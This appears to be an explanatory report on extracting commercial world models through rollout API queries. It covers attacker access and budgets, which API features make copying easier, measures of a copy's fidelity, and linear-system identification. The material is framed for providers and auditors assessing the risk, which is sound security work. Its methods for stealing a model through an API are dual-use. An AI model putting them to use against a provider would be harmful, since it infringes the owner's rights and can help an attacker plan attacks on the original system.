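# Extracting world models through rollout queries to an API

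## World models, rollouts and access through an API

A world model is a learned model that uses the history so far and an action to predict the next state or observation of an environment, and sometimes a reward. For example, it can take a camera image of a robot arm and the command "lower the gripper" and predict the next image, or a compressed description of that image. Engineers use world models to plan actions, to train robots and game-playing agents without wearing out real machines, and to test controllers before using them on real hardware. During 2026 several companies began selling access to world models through an API (application programming interface). A customer's program sends a request over the internet, and the company runs the model on its own servers and returns a simulated future, so the customer never receives the model itself.

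Someone who collects enough simulated futures from a world model can train a second model to make the same predictions. Security researchers call this model extraction, which means building an exact or approximate copy of a model from its answers to queries. The copy runs without fees or limits, and Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, warns that an attacker could use it to plan against the original system. The answers may also reveal something about the model's training data, the reward it predicts and the policy, the rule by which an agent chooses actions. World models are also commercially valuable. In September 2026 the chipmaker AMD announced that it would buy World Labs, one of the companies in this market, for about $8.2 billion in shares, according to 喻 (2026), in *谷歌发布新一代世界模型Genie 4，加强物理AI技术布局*.

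In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward, a "world model" is a learned account of how actions change the environment (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic World Modeling*). Computer-vision researchers often use the term for any generator of coherent video or 3D scenes. The definition above follows the reinforcement-learning usage. The difference matters in practice because one product sold as a world model returns a finished 3D scene rather than a sequence of predictions.

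### Inside a world model

Suppose a robot arm has a camera above it and a red block under its gripper. The first component, the encoder, turns the current camera image and the earlier images and actions into a list of numbers called the hidden state, or latent state. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as zₜ = e(hₜ), where hₜ is the history of observations up to time t and of the actions before it. The encoder needs the history because a single image cannot show whether the arm is already moving, or whether a second block sits behind the gripper.

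The second component holds the dynamics, the rule by which states follow from earlier states and actions. It is usually a probability distribution, which in a shortened form looks like this:

p(zₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | zₜ, aₜ)

A world model estimates the probability of each combination of next hidden state, next observation o and reward r, given the current hidden state z and the action a. Wang and colleagues' full version also includes a safety cost and a signal that the episode has ended. The reward comes from a small module called the reward head, which estimates how well the task is going. Some models also have a decoder that turns the hidden state back into a picture.

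Suppose the gripper hangs ten centimetres above the block, and a customer sends the current picture with three actions: lower the gripper by ten centimetres, close it, raise it again. The encoder turns the picture into a hidden state. The dynamics model uses that state and the first action to predict a second state, in which the fingers are on either side of the block. It uses the second state and second action to predict a third, in which the fingers press against the block, and the third state and third action to predict a fourth, in which the block is in the air. If the model has a decoder, the customer gets three pictures, and a reward head adds three numbers, perhaps 0, 0 and 1. Each step is a transition, which consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. The whole sequence is a rollout, and the number of steps in it, three here, is its horizon.

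Only the first picture came from a camera. Every later step starts from the model's previous prediction, so a small early mistake can grow. If the model places the gripper a centimetre too far left at step one, the fingers may close on air at step two and lift nothing at step three. Chu and colleagues treat the difference between predicting one step and composing many into a usable simulation as a difference in capability. It also matters to an attacker who wants a working copy, because a copy that predicts single steps well can still drift away from the original over a long rollout.

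In the same example, a customer can isolate the effect of one action by sending the same picture with only that action changed, such as closing the gripper two centimetres too early. The customer can also send an identical request ten times to see how much the model's predictions vary. If the block slips in two of the ten rollouts, the model's predicted chance of a slip is somewhere near a fifth, though ten is a small sample.

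The system may also include a policy. In planning, a search program tries many action sequences inside the model and sends the best one to the arm. In learning from imagination, engineers train the policy on predicted rollouts, after which it can run without the world model, though Wang and colleagues point out that it can still carry the regularities and biases of those rollouts. A customer can also bring their own policy and use the model only to test it. Parmar's list of the parts of a production system also includes an engine that repeatedly runs the dynamics forward and a memory store that supplies earlier episodes as context. The rollouts a customer receives may therefore depend on more than one trained network.

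### What different models give away

The data an attacker can collect depends on what the model predicts and how much of each prediction the API returns. Wang and colleagues sort world models into five overlapping families, three of which differ sharply in the data an API could return.

Models that generate observations return pictures or video. The best-known are Google DeepMind's interactive Genie models. A customer who sends the robot-arm request to such a model gets frames that show the block, the bench, the lighting and anything else the model fills in, some of which may resemble its training data. The frames contain no reward and no hidden state. The attacker has to train an encoder from scratch and work out from pixels alone which details affect what happens next.

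Other models, such as PlaNet and Dreamer, which learn control from images, predict entirely in the hidden state. If an API exposed those states, the attacker would no longer need to copy a video generator, only to fit a function that maps one list of numbers and an action to the next list. But the way the numbers encode a scene is specific to the model. Without the encoder, the attacker cannot start from a photograph of their own workbench, and without a decoder, it is hard to tell which numbers represent the block.

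MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, predicts only what a planner needs: reward, value (the total reward expected from here on) and a preference among actions. It never reconstructs the scene. Such a model might answer the robot-arm query with an expected reward of 0.8 and a strong preference for closing the gripper. From that answer, an attacker learns almost nothing about how the bench looks but a good deal about what the owner rewards and what the policy would do. The attacker's copy may also lack information that matters for safety. As Wang and colleagues note, two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that separates a safe action from an unsafe one. If that variable never affects the answers, an attacker cannot recover it from them.

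Some newer designs combine a world model with a policy. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists DreamZero, a "world-action model" that outputs future states and actions together. An API that returned both would reveal samples of the dynamics and the policy in a single response.

### Who can reach what

Parmar classifies attackers of world models by which parts of the system they can reach, how much they know about its design, and what they want.

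| Attacker | Access | Knowledge | Goal | Main techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Everything, including weights and gradients | Complete | Steer the policy | Input changes computed from gradients; poisoned dynamics |
| Grey-box | Queries to the API | Partial | Copy the model; degrade the policy | Extraction through rollout queries; adversarial inputs |
| Black-box | Input channels only, such as sensors | None | Push the system into unsafe states | Attacks transferred from other models; physical patches |
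| Insider | Training pipeline and data stores | Complete | Plant a backdoor; lasting sabotage | Poisoned training batches; altered checkpoints |
| Supply-chain | Pre-training data; upstream suppliers | Partial | Build bias into a foundation model | Poisoned web-scale data |

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Gradients measure how its output shifts when an input or a weight changes, and they make many attacks far easier. A grey-box attacker has neither, but can send starts and actions, read the rollouts, and draw on whatever the provider has published about the design. This level of access is ordinary. For example, the video-generation company Runway announced in *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) that its world model generates frame by frame and builds on its video model Gen-4.5, so any customer who has read the announcement has partial knowledge of the architecture. Parmar's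 suggested defences against white-box and grey-box attackers include query rate limits.

In much of machine-learning security, a "black-box" attacker can query a model and read the answers without knowing how the model works. Parmar's black-box attacker has less access, with only an input channel such as a camera feed and no rollouts to learn from. Papers on "black-box extraction" of other kinds of model therefore often describe an attacker whom Parmar's table would place in or very near the grey-box row.

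White-box access to a world model is sometimes legal, because some developers release the weights. In September 2026, Runway announced an open-weights world-action model for robots, with public release planned for the following months (*Introducing Praxis-1*, 2026). Anyone who downloads such a model has its weights and no reason to rebuild it from queries.

### Extraction, distillation and stolen weights

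Extracting a model through its API requires only a customer account, whereas stealing its weights requires breaking into a server or bribing someone who has access. Extraction produces an approximation rather than the model itself, and its quality depends on which queries the attacker sends and how many. An attacker can therefore obtain a usable copy even if the weights are perfectly secured.

Distillation is harder to separate from extraction because the technique can be identical. Distilling a model means training another model on its outputs. Companies routinely do this to their own models to get smaller, cheaper versions, and a provider can license customers to do the same. The difference is whether the provider has given permission. Permission is set out in a contract, so inspecting the copy won't show whether it was given.

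Extraction is especially hard to distinguish from ordinary use with world models, because providers invite customers to collect rollouts in bulk. Runway, for example, advertises its robotics model as a source of synthetic data for training policies. A robotics firm might generate ten thousand rollouts of its arm and train a grasping policy on them, as advertised. If the firm then fits a dynamics model to the same files, it has extracted part of Runway's world model, but Runway's request logs would look the same in both cases. A provider that wants to forbid extraction therefore has to specify what customers may train on the rollouts, since a limit on downloads would also restrict heavy users who use the model as advertised.

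### What was on sale by late 2026

Genie 4 is the most prominent service and the newest. Google DeepMind showed a research preview on 27 October 2026, and Google opened it to developers on 19 November. Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026) lists interactive 720p worlds, native audio and real-time controls. Users start with text and image prompts, according to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*. The remaining details come from 凤凰网's *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Google's documentation. The user steers with a keyboard and can type instructions mid-session to change the weather, the lighting or the objects in the scene. Video runs at 24 frames a second for at most 120 seconds, so a full session yields 2,880 frames. It costs about $6.05 a minute, and daily caps range from 50 to 1,000 requests depending on the customer's payment tier.

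Several of those details make the model harder to copy. The picture responds to a key press after 0.2 to 0.5 seconds on a fast connection, or roughly 5 to 12 frames, so an attacker has to work out which frame reflects which action before using the data as transitions. Customers cannot re-enter a session once it has ended. To try a different action from the same moment, they have to start again from the prompt or image and hope the world unfolds the same way. Google also relies on its general-purpose model Gemini to keep the state of the world coherent, so the rollouts reflect two models, and a copy would have to imitate their joint behaviour.

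Odyssey, a start-up, opened its API to all developers in January 2026. One of its services closely resembles the robot-arm request described earlier. *The GPT-2 Moment for World Models Is Here* (Cameron, 2026) explains that the developer supplies a prompt, a set of actions at precise time steps, quality settings and a target length, and the model returns a video. The customer therefore controls the start, the action sequence and the horizon, and such requests suit a script that runs overnight. Odyssey also sells live streams that a program can steer as they play. The model behind these services, Odyssey-2 Pro, produces 720p video at 22 frames a second and can run for minutes.

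Runway's robotics SDK (a software kit for calling the API) comes closest to the robot arm. It generates video conditioned on robot commands, from several camera views if the customer wants them, and lets customers explore alternative actions (counterfactuals) without any hardware. This video is more useful to an attacker than a walk through a generated street, because the actions are precise and a robotics firm would pay to know their effects. Runway reports a correlation of 0.95 between how policies perform inside its world model and how they perform in reality, which gives some idea of how useful a good copy would be. Access is more limited, however. Runway took requests for early access through a form in 2025, and its *Building Real-World Intelligence* directs robotics customers to a sales team. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) presents a later model for general interactive scenes,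 which takes typed actions and camera movements and has no preset session length, but the company released it as a research preview.

*Announcing the World API* (World Labs, 2026) describes a different kind of service under a similar name. It takes text, images or video and returns a complete 3D environment, which customers can explore in a browser or load into robotics simulators such as MuJoCo and NVIDIA's Isaac Sim. If a robot arm knocks over a cup there, the simulator computes the fall from physical equations. A customer could extract the scene generator by collecting thousands of scenes and training a rival on them, but transitions recorded in MuJoCo would reflect MuJoCo's physics rather than anything World Labs' model had learned.

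### How much direct evidence there is

Direct experiments on extracting world models are scarce. A convincing one would query a served model through its API, train a copy on the rollouts and measure the copy's fidelity (how closely its predictions match the served model's) over long horizons as well as single steps. Parmar's paper names the attack but gives it only one short paragraph, and the fidelity figure there, about 80 per cent, comes from someone else's work. Parmar's own experiment was on sabotage. It disturbed the first observation fed to a small recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) and tracked the error over 30 steps. At the first step the error was 2.26 times that of a comparison model without memory, and by the fifth it had fallen to a small fraction of the comparison model's. The experiment measured how a disturbance travels through a rollout, so it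 does not show how many rollouts it takes to build a copy.

The larger 2026 surveys also focus mainly on sabotage. Wang and colleagues ask how errors in a world model lead to unsafe decisions. Their overview gives a representative attack for each of six stages in the model's life, from data collection to later updates, and none of these attacks is extraction. Liu and colleagues open with poisoned data, backdoors, spoofed sensors and other ways of corrupting a robot's predictions, and the seven security properties they emphasise concern whether those predictions and the feedback behind them are sound. These priorities are sensible for robot safety, but the surveys offer very little evidence about whether a customer could copy a model through repeated queries. A provider assessing that risk has to rely mostly on theory and on experiments with other kinds of model.

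## Stating the attacker's access, budget and measure of success

An attacker with enough calls can copy almost any model that answers queries, if the definition of a copy is loose enough. To assess the risk usefully, a provider therefore has to specify what a particular attacker can send, how often, what the API returns, and what result would count as success. An auditor can then attempt the extraction under those conditions and report whether it worked.

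Researchers often leave the attacker's access, budget and measure of success unstated. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that only a small fraction defined the attacker explicitly. In some of those, the experiments did not match the definition. The review sorted the attackers into 24 combinations of knowledge, and no combination covered more than 11 papers, so most of the published results cannot be compared fairly. The terms in this section come from research on language models and image classifiers and from reinforcement-learning theory, and only a few of the examples come from world models.

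### Two budgets and an interface

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) describes an attacker on a language model using three parameters, (Q, D, P). The query budget Q is the total number of API calls the attacker can make. The data budget D is the number of distinct prompts available to the attacker. The interface profile P lists what the API accepts, what the provider does to the output, and what the API returns.

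Papers on language-model extraction usually give a single number of queries and assume that the attacker sends each prompt once. That number doesn't distinguish an attacker who is short of prompts from one who is short of calls. An attacker with 5,000 prompts and 20,000 calls can send every prompt four times and keep the best answers, while one with 20,000 prompts and 5,000 calls has to choose which quarter of them to send. If the provider halves the call allowance, the first attacker can still send every prompt twice, but the second can send only half as many prompts as before. Good prompts take effort to write and repeat calls cost only the API fee, so there is no reason to expect the two budgets to rise together. In Libon and colleagues' test of one defence, raising the number of calls (Q) while holding the number of prompts (D) fixed undid most of the protection.

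The interface profile, meaning what the API accepts and returns, can matter as much as either number. A language-model API may accept a sampling temperature, or a "prefill", which is a few opening words of the answer that the caller supplies. The provider may then filter, shorten or summarise the output, and may return text alone or text with the probability of each token. Providers change these things often, so a test result holds only for that API as it stood on the day of the test. Anthropic stopped accepting prefills starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and many companies have restricted token probabilities because these probabilities help with extraction.

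Libon and colleagues count all of the attacker's local computation as free, including cleaning the data and training the copy, because a provider has no control over machines it does not own. This assumption is sensible for setting limits but less helpful for guessing who would attempt an attack, since training a video world model may well cost more than the API calls. Oliynyk and colleagues object that a query count doesn't account for how hard the target is to copy and is hard to interpret outside a laboratory. They suggest relating the count to the size of the model or its training set, or converting it into money. They also distinguish the budget, which is a ceiling, from the number of queries an attack needs, which may be far lower. A provider can work out the ceiling from its price list and rate limits, but it has to run an experiment to find out how many queries an attack needs.

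### Adapting the framework to rollouts

Libon and colleagues' framework covers prompts and text. The version below adapts it to rollouts and has not been tested experimentally.

The number of calls means little without the horizon. A limit of 1,000 calls a day allows 1,000 transitions if each rollout has one step and 300,000 if each has 300. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis on learning from limited access to an environment, counts a single transition as one sample under some kinds of access, and notes that a full trajectory then uses as many samples as it has steps. That difference doesn't matter for the thesis's results, which concern broad rates of growth, but it does matter for a provider setting a limit. Transitions also differ in how useful they are. The 2,880 frames of a full Genie 4 session all come from one start, and neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene.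 An attacker who collected single steps from 2,880 different photographs would have the same number of frames but much more variety.

The data budget also has two parts, because a world model takes a starting scene and a series of actions as input. A script can produce a million action sequences in seconds. Starting scenes are scarcer, because each is a picture or clip of a plausible scene, and an attacker who wants to copy a model's knowledge of one robot needs scenes with that robot in them. Good action sequences also take some effort, since random commands mostly move the arm through empty air. To get sequences in which the gripper touches an object, the attacker needs a scripted routine or a policy that already partly works. An assessment should therefore give the number of distinct starting scenes and explain where the actions come from.

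It should also describe what the attacker already has. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish attackers who hold data like the target's own training set, data from the same general problem, unrelated data, or no real data at all. A rival robotics firm with years of logs from similar arms is in a much better position than someone with stock photographs. They also note that earlier papers mostly overlooked pre-trained models, which can give an attacker a head start. Pre-trained world models are easy to find. NVIDIA publishes its Cosmos3 Nano world model under an open licence, so an attacker could start with it and use the collected rollouts to train only for the ways the target differs.

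The remaining entry is the interface profile. For a rollout API it comes down to a list of yes-or-no questions.

| Can the caller… | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|
| choose the starting image or clip? | Scenes of their own choosing, though the encoder still has to guess speeds and hidden objects |
| set the full state? | Any transition on demand, including rare ones |
| branch from a saved state? | Many actions from the same moment, without paying again for the steps before it |
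| fix the random seed? | Rollouts that differ only because the actions differ |
| read hidden states? | Examples of the dynamics as lists of numbers, with no pixels to interpret |
| read rewards? | Training data for a copy of the reward head |
| read values? | A summary of many future steps in one number |
| read uncertainty? | Probabilities without repeated sampling, and a guide to where the model is weak |

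*The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) uses "generative model" for access that lets the learner choose any state and action and sample the next state and reward. With a "local simulator", the learner can return only to states it has already visited. In ordinary online access, the environment picks the starting state and the learner plays forward from there. A learner might also get a fixed distribution of useful starting states, much as a provider might offer a library of preset scenes. A learner with a generative model can imitate a local simulator, and one with a local simulator can imitate online access, but not the reverse. Genie 4 falls between these cases, because users choose the opening image or text but cannot return to a later point in the rollout.

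Being able to set any state is less useful to an attacker than it sounds, because most arbitrary states are implausible. If a caller makes up a list of numbers and submits it as a hidden state, it may not correspond to any scene, and the model's prediction from it will then be worthless. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) argues for local access because a state that the learner has already visited is known to be plausible, and most simulators can return to it by loading a saved checkpoint.

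Branching from a saved state reduces the number of transitions an attacker needs. Suppose the attacker wants to try 20 different actions at step 50. With a saved state, this takes 50 steps to get there and one more for each action, or 70 transitions in all. Without one, the attacker has to run 51 steps 20 times, which takes 1,020 transitions. The 20 rollouts may also reach different scenes, because chance events along the way will differ. If the server's computation is repeatable, the attacker can prevent this by replaying the same 50 steps with the same seed and changing only the last action, but that still takes 1,020 transitions. Some models already let users set the seed. For example, NVIDIA's instructions for running one of its video models locally include a request with the seed set to 4.

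It is less clear how much these powers help in general. Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a learner that can return to earlier states still cannot feasibly find the best policy in a given collection, even when the collection contains an optimal policy. They contrast this with an earlier proof that the same ability makes learning feasible for methods that estimate values. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that almost all algorithm research has ignored what a simulator offers beyond plain trajectories. All of this work is about learning to act well, not copying the dynamics. A provider should count branching as an advantage to the attacker, but there is no general figure for its size.

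Of the outputs an API can return, uncertainty may be the easiest to underrate. In the robot-arm example, two slips in ten repeats suggested a slip chance of about a fifth. That estimate has a standard error of 13 percentage points, and reducing it to one point would take about 1,600 repeats. An API that returned the slip probability with each prediction would supply the same information in a single call. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reviewed 44 papers, and every paper that compared plain labels with probabilities from image classifiers found that probabilities produced the better copy.

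A provider can fill in most of the profile from its own documentation. NVIDIA's hosted version of Cosmos3 Nano is an example, although nobody has much reason to extract this particular model because its weights are public. Its forward-dynamics mode takes an image and a series of actions and returns a video. Its policy mode takes an image and returns a video and a predicted action. Its inverse-dynamics mode takes a video and returns the actions that the model infers from it, so someone with unlabelled robot footage could use it to turn the footage into transitions. These three modes share one address but would need three different profiles. According to NVIDIA's *API Reference*, one specialist policy returns 32 rows of eight numbers and no video. NVIDIA also screens the inputs, limits request rates and watermarks the images and videos, although the action numbers carry no visual watermark.

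### What would count as a copy

An attacker might want the model's exact parameters, a copy that matches it on every input, a copy that matches it on one kind of task, or just a model good enough to plan with. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) draws most of these distinctions for image classifiers.

An attacker cannot recover the exact parameters of most networks, however many queries they send. In a common type of network, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out leaves every output unchanged, as does reordering the units along with their weights. Many different sets of weights therefore produce identical behaviour, and the attacker cannot use queries to determine which set the provider has. A world model's hidden state adds more freedom of this kind, because two models can encode the same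 scene with numbers in a different order and still make the same predictions. Under a test that compares weights, the provider would always appear secure, even if the attacker had copied the model's behaviour.

Matching the served model on every input, which Jagielski and colleagues call functionally equivalent extraction, is possible in principle but often infeasible in practice. They construct two-layer networks of width 3k that take on the order of pᵏ queries to extract, where p is the number of values each input can have. For ordinary image pixels p is 256, so a network only 12 units wide could take over four billion queries. These networks return zero almost everywhere, and the attacker has to find the tiny region where they don't. A world model could have similarly rare behavior, such as an odd response to one particular arrangement of objects. Complete success is also hard to confirm,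 even for an auditor with both sets of weights, because deciding whether two networks always agree is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case.

Fidelity on a task is more practical. Jagielski and colleagues define it as how often the copy and the original agree, given a chosen distribution of inputs and a rule for when two outputs are similar. For a rollout API, the distribution covers starting states and action sequences, and measured fidelity can depend heavily on which ones are chosen. A copy might agree with the served model on 95 per cent of ordinary grasps but only 40 per cent of grasps near the edge of the table, so an auditor who tested only ordinary grasps would overestimate its fidelity near the edge.

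Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft, where the attacker wants the model's abilities, from reconnaissance, where the attacker wants to prepare an attack on the original. A thief needs a copy that performs well, and it doesn't have to agree with the served model where that model is wrong. Someone planning an attack on a robot that relies on the served model needs to know the model's mistakes, because the plan would exploit them.

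A model's mistakes also seem to be the hardest part to copy. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber trained 180 copies of each of three image classifiers and found that the copies reproduced correct answers much more reliably than incorrect ones. For a strong attacker, the more accurate classifiers were therefore easier to copy. Nobody seems to have checked whether the same pattern holds for world models. If it does, improving a model would make it easier to steal, though its remaining errors would still be relatively hard to learn.

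### One step and many

The simplest measure of fidelity is one-step error. The auditor gives the served model and the copy the same history and action and compares their next predictions. If the output is a list of joint angles, the difference is easy to calculate. For images, it is better to compare the positions of the objects that matter than to compare pixels. A slight change in lighting alters every pixel without affecting the grasp, and the pixel difference would be small for a block two centimetres out of place, even though that error ruins the grasp.

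To measure error after k steps, the auditor gives both models the same starting point and the same actions, then lets each run on its own predictions without correction. A sensible test reports the error at several horizons, perhaps 1, 5, 15 and 30 steps, because two copies with the same one-step error can drift from the original at very different speeds.

If the model's predictions are random, the comparison has to cover whole distributions. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If the served model gives the block a 20 per cent chance of slipping and the copy gives it 26 per cent, the distance is at least 0.06. Parmar uses the average of this distance to define how far a world model departs from the real environment in the situations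 where people use it. The same formula measures a copy's infidelity if the served model replaces the real environment. Nobody can calculate the distance directly for video because there are too many possible videos, but an auditor can pick events that matter, such as a slip, a collision or a toppled object, and use the largest difference found as a lower limit.

Small one-step errors can add up to large errors in a policy's predicted value. The standard result on this is the simulation lemma, first proved in 2002. A policy's value is the total reward it can expect from a given state, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount γ is below 1. If no step can earn more than 1, the highest possible value is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for a discount of 0.9 and 100 for a discount of 0.99.

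Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, compare two models that share the same states and actions. Let ε be the largest error in the predicted reward, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the two models' one-step predictions. The original lemma then limits the difference in value to

|V − V̂| ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)²

where V is the policy's value in the served model and V̂ its value in the copy. The error in the dynamics has a squared term beneath it because it does damage twice over. The copy can go wrong at any of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, and each time it does, it can spoil roughly that many later rewards. A wrong reward affects only its own step.

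Suppose the copy predicts rewards perfectly and has a one-step distance of 0.01, so that it misplaces at most 1 per cent of the probability at each step. With a discount of 0.9, the lemma limits the value error to 0.9 × 0.01/0.01, or 0.9 out of a possible 10 (9 per cent). With a discount of 0.99, which gives later rewards more weight, the limit for the same copy is 0.99 × 0.01/0.0001, or 99 out of a possible 100, which guarantees almost nothing.

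Part of that 99 comes from the method of proof. The usual argument adds another 1 per cent of error at every step, even for probability on which the two models already disagree. Lobel and Parr instead track the share of probability on which the models still agree. At least 99 per cent of that share remains after each step, so the total variation distance after k steps is at most 1 − 0.99ᵏ, or about 0.10 after 10 steps and 0.63 after 100. With exact rewards, their bound on the value error is 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

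| Discount | Highest possible value | Original limit on the error | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |

This bound cannot be tightened without extra assumptions, because Lobel and Parr give a pair of models that reaches it exactly. In a robot version of their example, the served model predicts that a gripper holding a block will hold it forever and earn a reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 100. The copy predicts a 1 per cent chance of dropping the block at each step, after which the block stays down and the reward is 0. The discounted total under the copy is therefore 50.3.

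### Why a poor guarantee can hide a useful copy

In that example, the copy makes its largest error at every step, the error always reduces the reward, and the arm never recovers. Errors often do less harm in real tasks. A block that lands a little to the left still ends up in the bowl, and an error that makes one grasp look too easy may cancel another that makes the next look too hard. The lemma also uses the largest error over all states, including states that the attacker will never visit.

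*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma that doesn't depend on the copy's error in the worst state. It uses the copy's error on the data the learner collected, plus a term for how far the new policy departs from the policy that collected the data. This is closer to the situation of an attacker who, for example, gathered rollouts of slow, careful grasps. The attacker has good evidence about those grasps, but can rely on the copy less as plans differ more from them.

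An attacker can also plan well with inaccurate values if the copy ranks the plans correctly. If the served model gives two plans values of 100 and 60, and the copy gives them 50 and 30, the attacker still picks the same plan and loses nothing. Lobel and Parr show that the loss from using the policy with the highest value in the copy is at most twice the value error. With a discount of 0.99 and a one-step distance of 0.01, that bound is 99.5 out of 100, which is almost uninformative when the actual loss may be zero. If the attacker plans ten steps ahead, acts, looks at the result and plans again, the copy's errors at step 100 hardly matter.

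A copy with a low average error can still produce terrible plans, and neither the average nor the lemma will reveal this. A planner searches for the actions with the best predicted outcomes instead of sampling situations evenly, and Wang and colleagues explain that such a search tends to pick actions whose outcomes the model overestimates. If the copy wrongly predicts that the gripper can pass through the corner of a table, a planner that tries thousands of routes may well choose one through that corner.

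### Testing the plans themselves

The auditor can compare the copy with the served model directly by giving both the same start and the same candidate action sequences, then recording whether they rank the same sequence first. This test is slightly too strict, since two plans worth 0.81 and 0.80 are interchangeable. For a fairer score, the auditor runs the copy's top-ranked plan in the served model and compares its reward with that of the served model's own top-ranked plan.

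Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation* uses a related test with eight robot policies on manipulation tasks, although it compares a world model with reality rather than with a copy. An auditor could run the same policies in the served model and in a suspected copy. With only eight policies, a copy could rank them correctly and still misjudge a ninth, but a test like this measures what customers pay for. Runway's *Offline Policy Evaluation* offers to find missed grasps and collisions before a customer tries a policy on hardware. A copy that found the same failures could replace that service even if its images were blurry.

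Some important knowledge does not appear in any single rollout. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built around questions about a whole environment, such as whether one state can be reached from another. It has 43 small grid worlds with three tasks in each. An agent first explores a world without reward. It then has to fill in hidden parts of a final frame, report when the world's rules changed, or find actions that lead to a target arrangement.

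Each task has a counterpart for checking a copy. The auditor can cover the block in a picture and have both models predict where it will be when the cover comes off. The auditor can also give both models a recording in which the bench suddenly becomes slippery, and see whether their predictions start to fail at the same frame. Or the auditor can look for a way to get the block behind the bowl in each model, and check that what works in one works in the other. A copy that has only memorised common movements might predict the next frame very well but do badly on all three tests. Grid-world authors know the right answers because they wrote the rules. With a commercial video model, the auditor can check fidelity only against the served model itself, and each check requires another rollout.

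### Writing it down

A complete statement for the robot arm might read as follows, with illustrative numbers. The attacker is one customer with one account for 30 days. They can make 20,000 calls with a horizon of 30, or 600,000 transitions in total. They have 2,000 photographs of suitable workbenches and a scripted grasping routine to generate actions. They can choose the starting image and the actions, but cannot save states or fix the seed. They receive video and a reward at each step. They start from a public video model and have unlimited computing power. The attack is tested on 500 new starts with 64 candidate plans each. It succeeds if, in at least 400 cases, the plan that the copy ranks first earns at least 95 per cent of the best available reward.

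As a control, the auditor should run the same test on a model built without the API, from whatever else the attacker could plausibly get, and report the difference. If the public video model already reaches that standard in 380 cases without any of the provider's rollouts, a result of 400 means the attacker gained little from the API. Libon and colleagues similarly recommend basing budgets on the attacker's next-best alternative rather than on the size of a convenient dataset.

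They also recommend testing several attackers. For the robot arm, that could mean repeating the exercise with 2,000 calls and with 200,000, with the rewards hidden, and with a seed that the caller can fix. Comparing the results would show the provider which of its design choices the attacker depends on. If the provider later adds saved states to the API, the old result no longer applies and the auditor has to run the test again.

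## How a copy is built from rollouts

An attacker can copy some dynamics exactly, with a handful of transitions and some algebra. The simplest case is linear and free of noise, and the API returns every state variable. The next state x is then a fixed matrix A times the current state, plus a fixed matrix B times the action a:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B aₜ

Commercial world models are far more complicated than linear systems, but the linear case shows exactly which rollouts determine a copy and which leave parts of it undetermined. These exact results come from control theory. Most of the extraction experiments below used classifiers, and the work on video world models concerns developers who distil their own models.

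For example, suppose a cart has one state variable, its speed, and one action, a push. The next speed is p times the current speed plus q times the push, and the attacker wants to find p and q. A rollout starts at speed 2. The attacker sends a push of 0 and the speed falls to 1.8, so p is 0.9. The attacker then sends a push of 1 and the speed rises to 2.12. Without the push it would have been 1.62, so q is 0.5. If the attacker had sent 0 both times, the second speed would have been 1.62, which p already predicts, and q would still be unknown.

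A robot arm with six joints, four of them motorised, works the same way on a larger scale. The angle and speed of each joint make 12 state variables, and the motor commands make 4 action variables. A holds 144 unknown numbers and B holds 48, or 192 in all. Each transition supplies 12 equations, so 16 transitions supply 192. These equations have a single solution if the transitions are linearly independent, which means that no state-action pair is a weighted sum of the others. The attacker writes the 16 pairs as the columns of a square matrix Z and the 16 resulting states as the columns of a matrix X⁺, then calculates

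[A B] = X⁺ Z⁻¹

The copy is then exact for every start and every action, including those the attacker never tried.

One rollout of 16 steps can supply all of this. *Experiment design using prior knowledge on controllability and stabilizability* (Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel, 2025) gives a procedure for any controllable system, meaning one that the actions can steer into any state. The procedure chooses each action based on the states so far. If the newest state is not a weighted sum of earlier ones, any action will do. Otherwise, the procedure picks an action that does not fit the linear relation between the earlier states and actions. In both cases, the step adds a transition that is independent of the earlier ones.

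That procedure needs an API that returns each state before the caller chooses the next action, as a live stream does. Odyssey's video service instead takes the whole action sequence in advance. Shakouri and colleagues' condition requires at least 64 steps for a fixed sequence to work on every controllable system of this size from every starting state. The number is high because it covers the worst case. Sixteen random commands would almost always be enough for a noiseless arm, although the equations might be so nearly redundant that rounding errors spoil the answer.

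### Actions and starts that leave gaps

The attacker can't learn the effect of an action they never try. If they never use the fourth motor, the fourth column of B is multiplied by zero in every equation, so any values in that column fit the data. If two motors always receive equal commands, the attacker learns only the sum of their effects.

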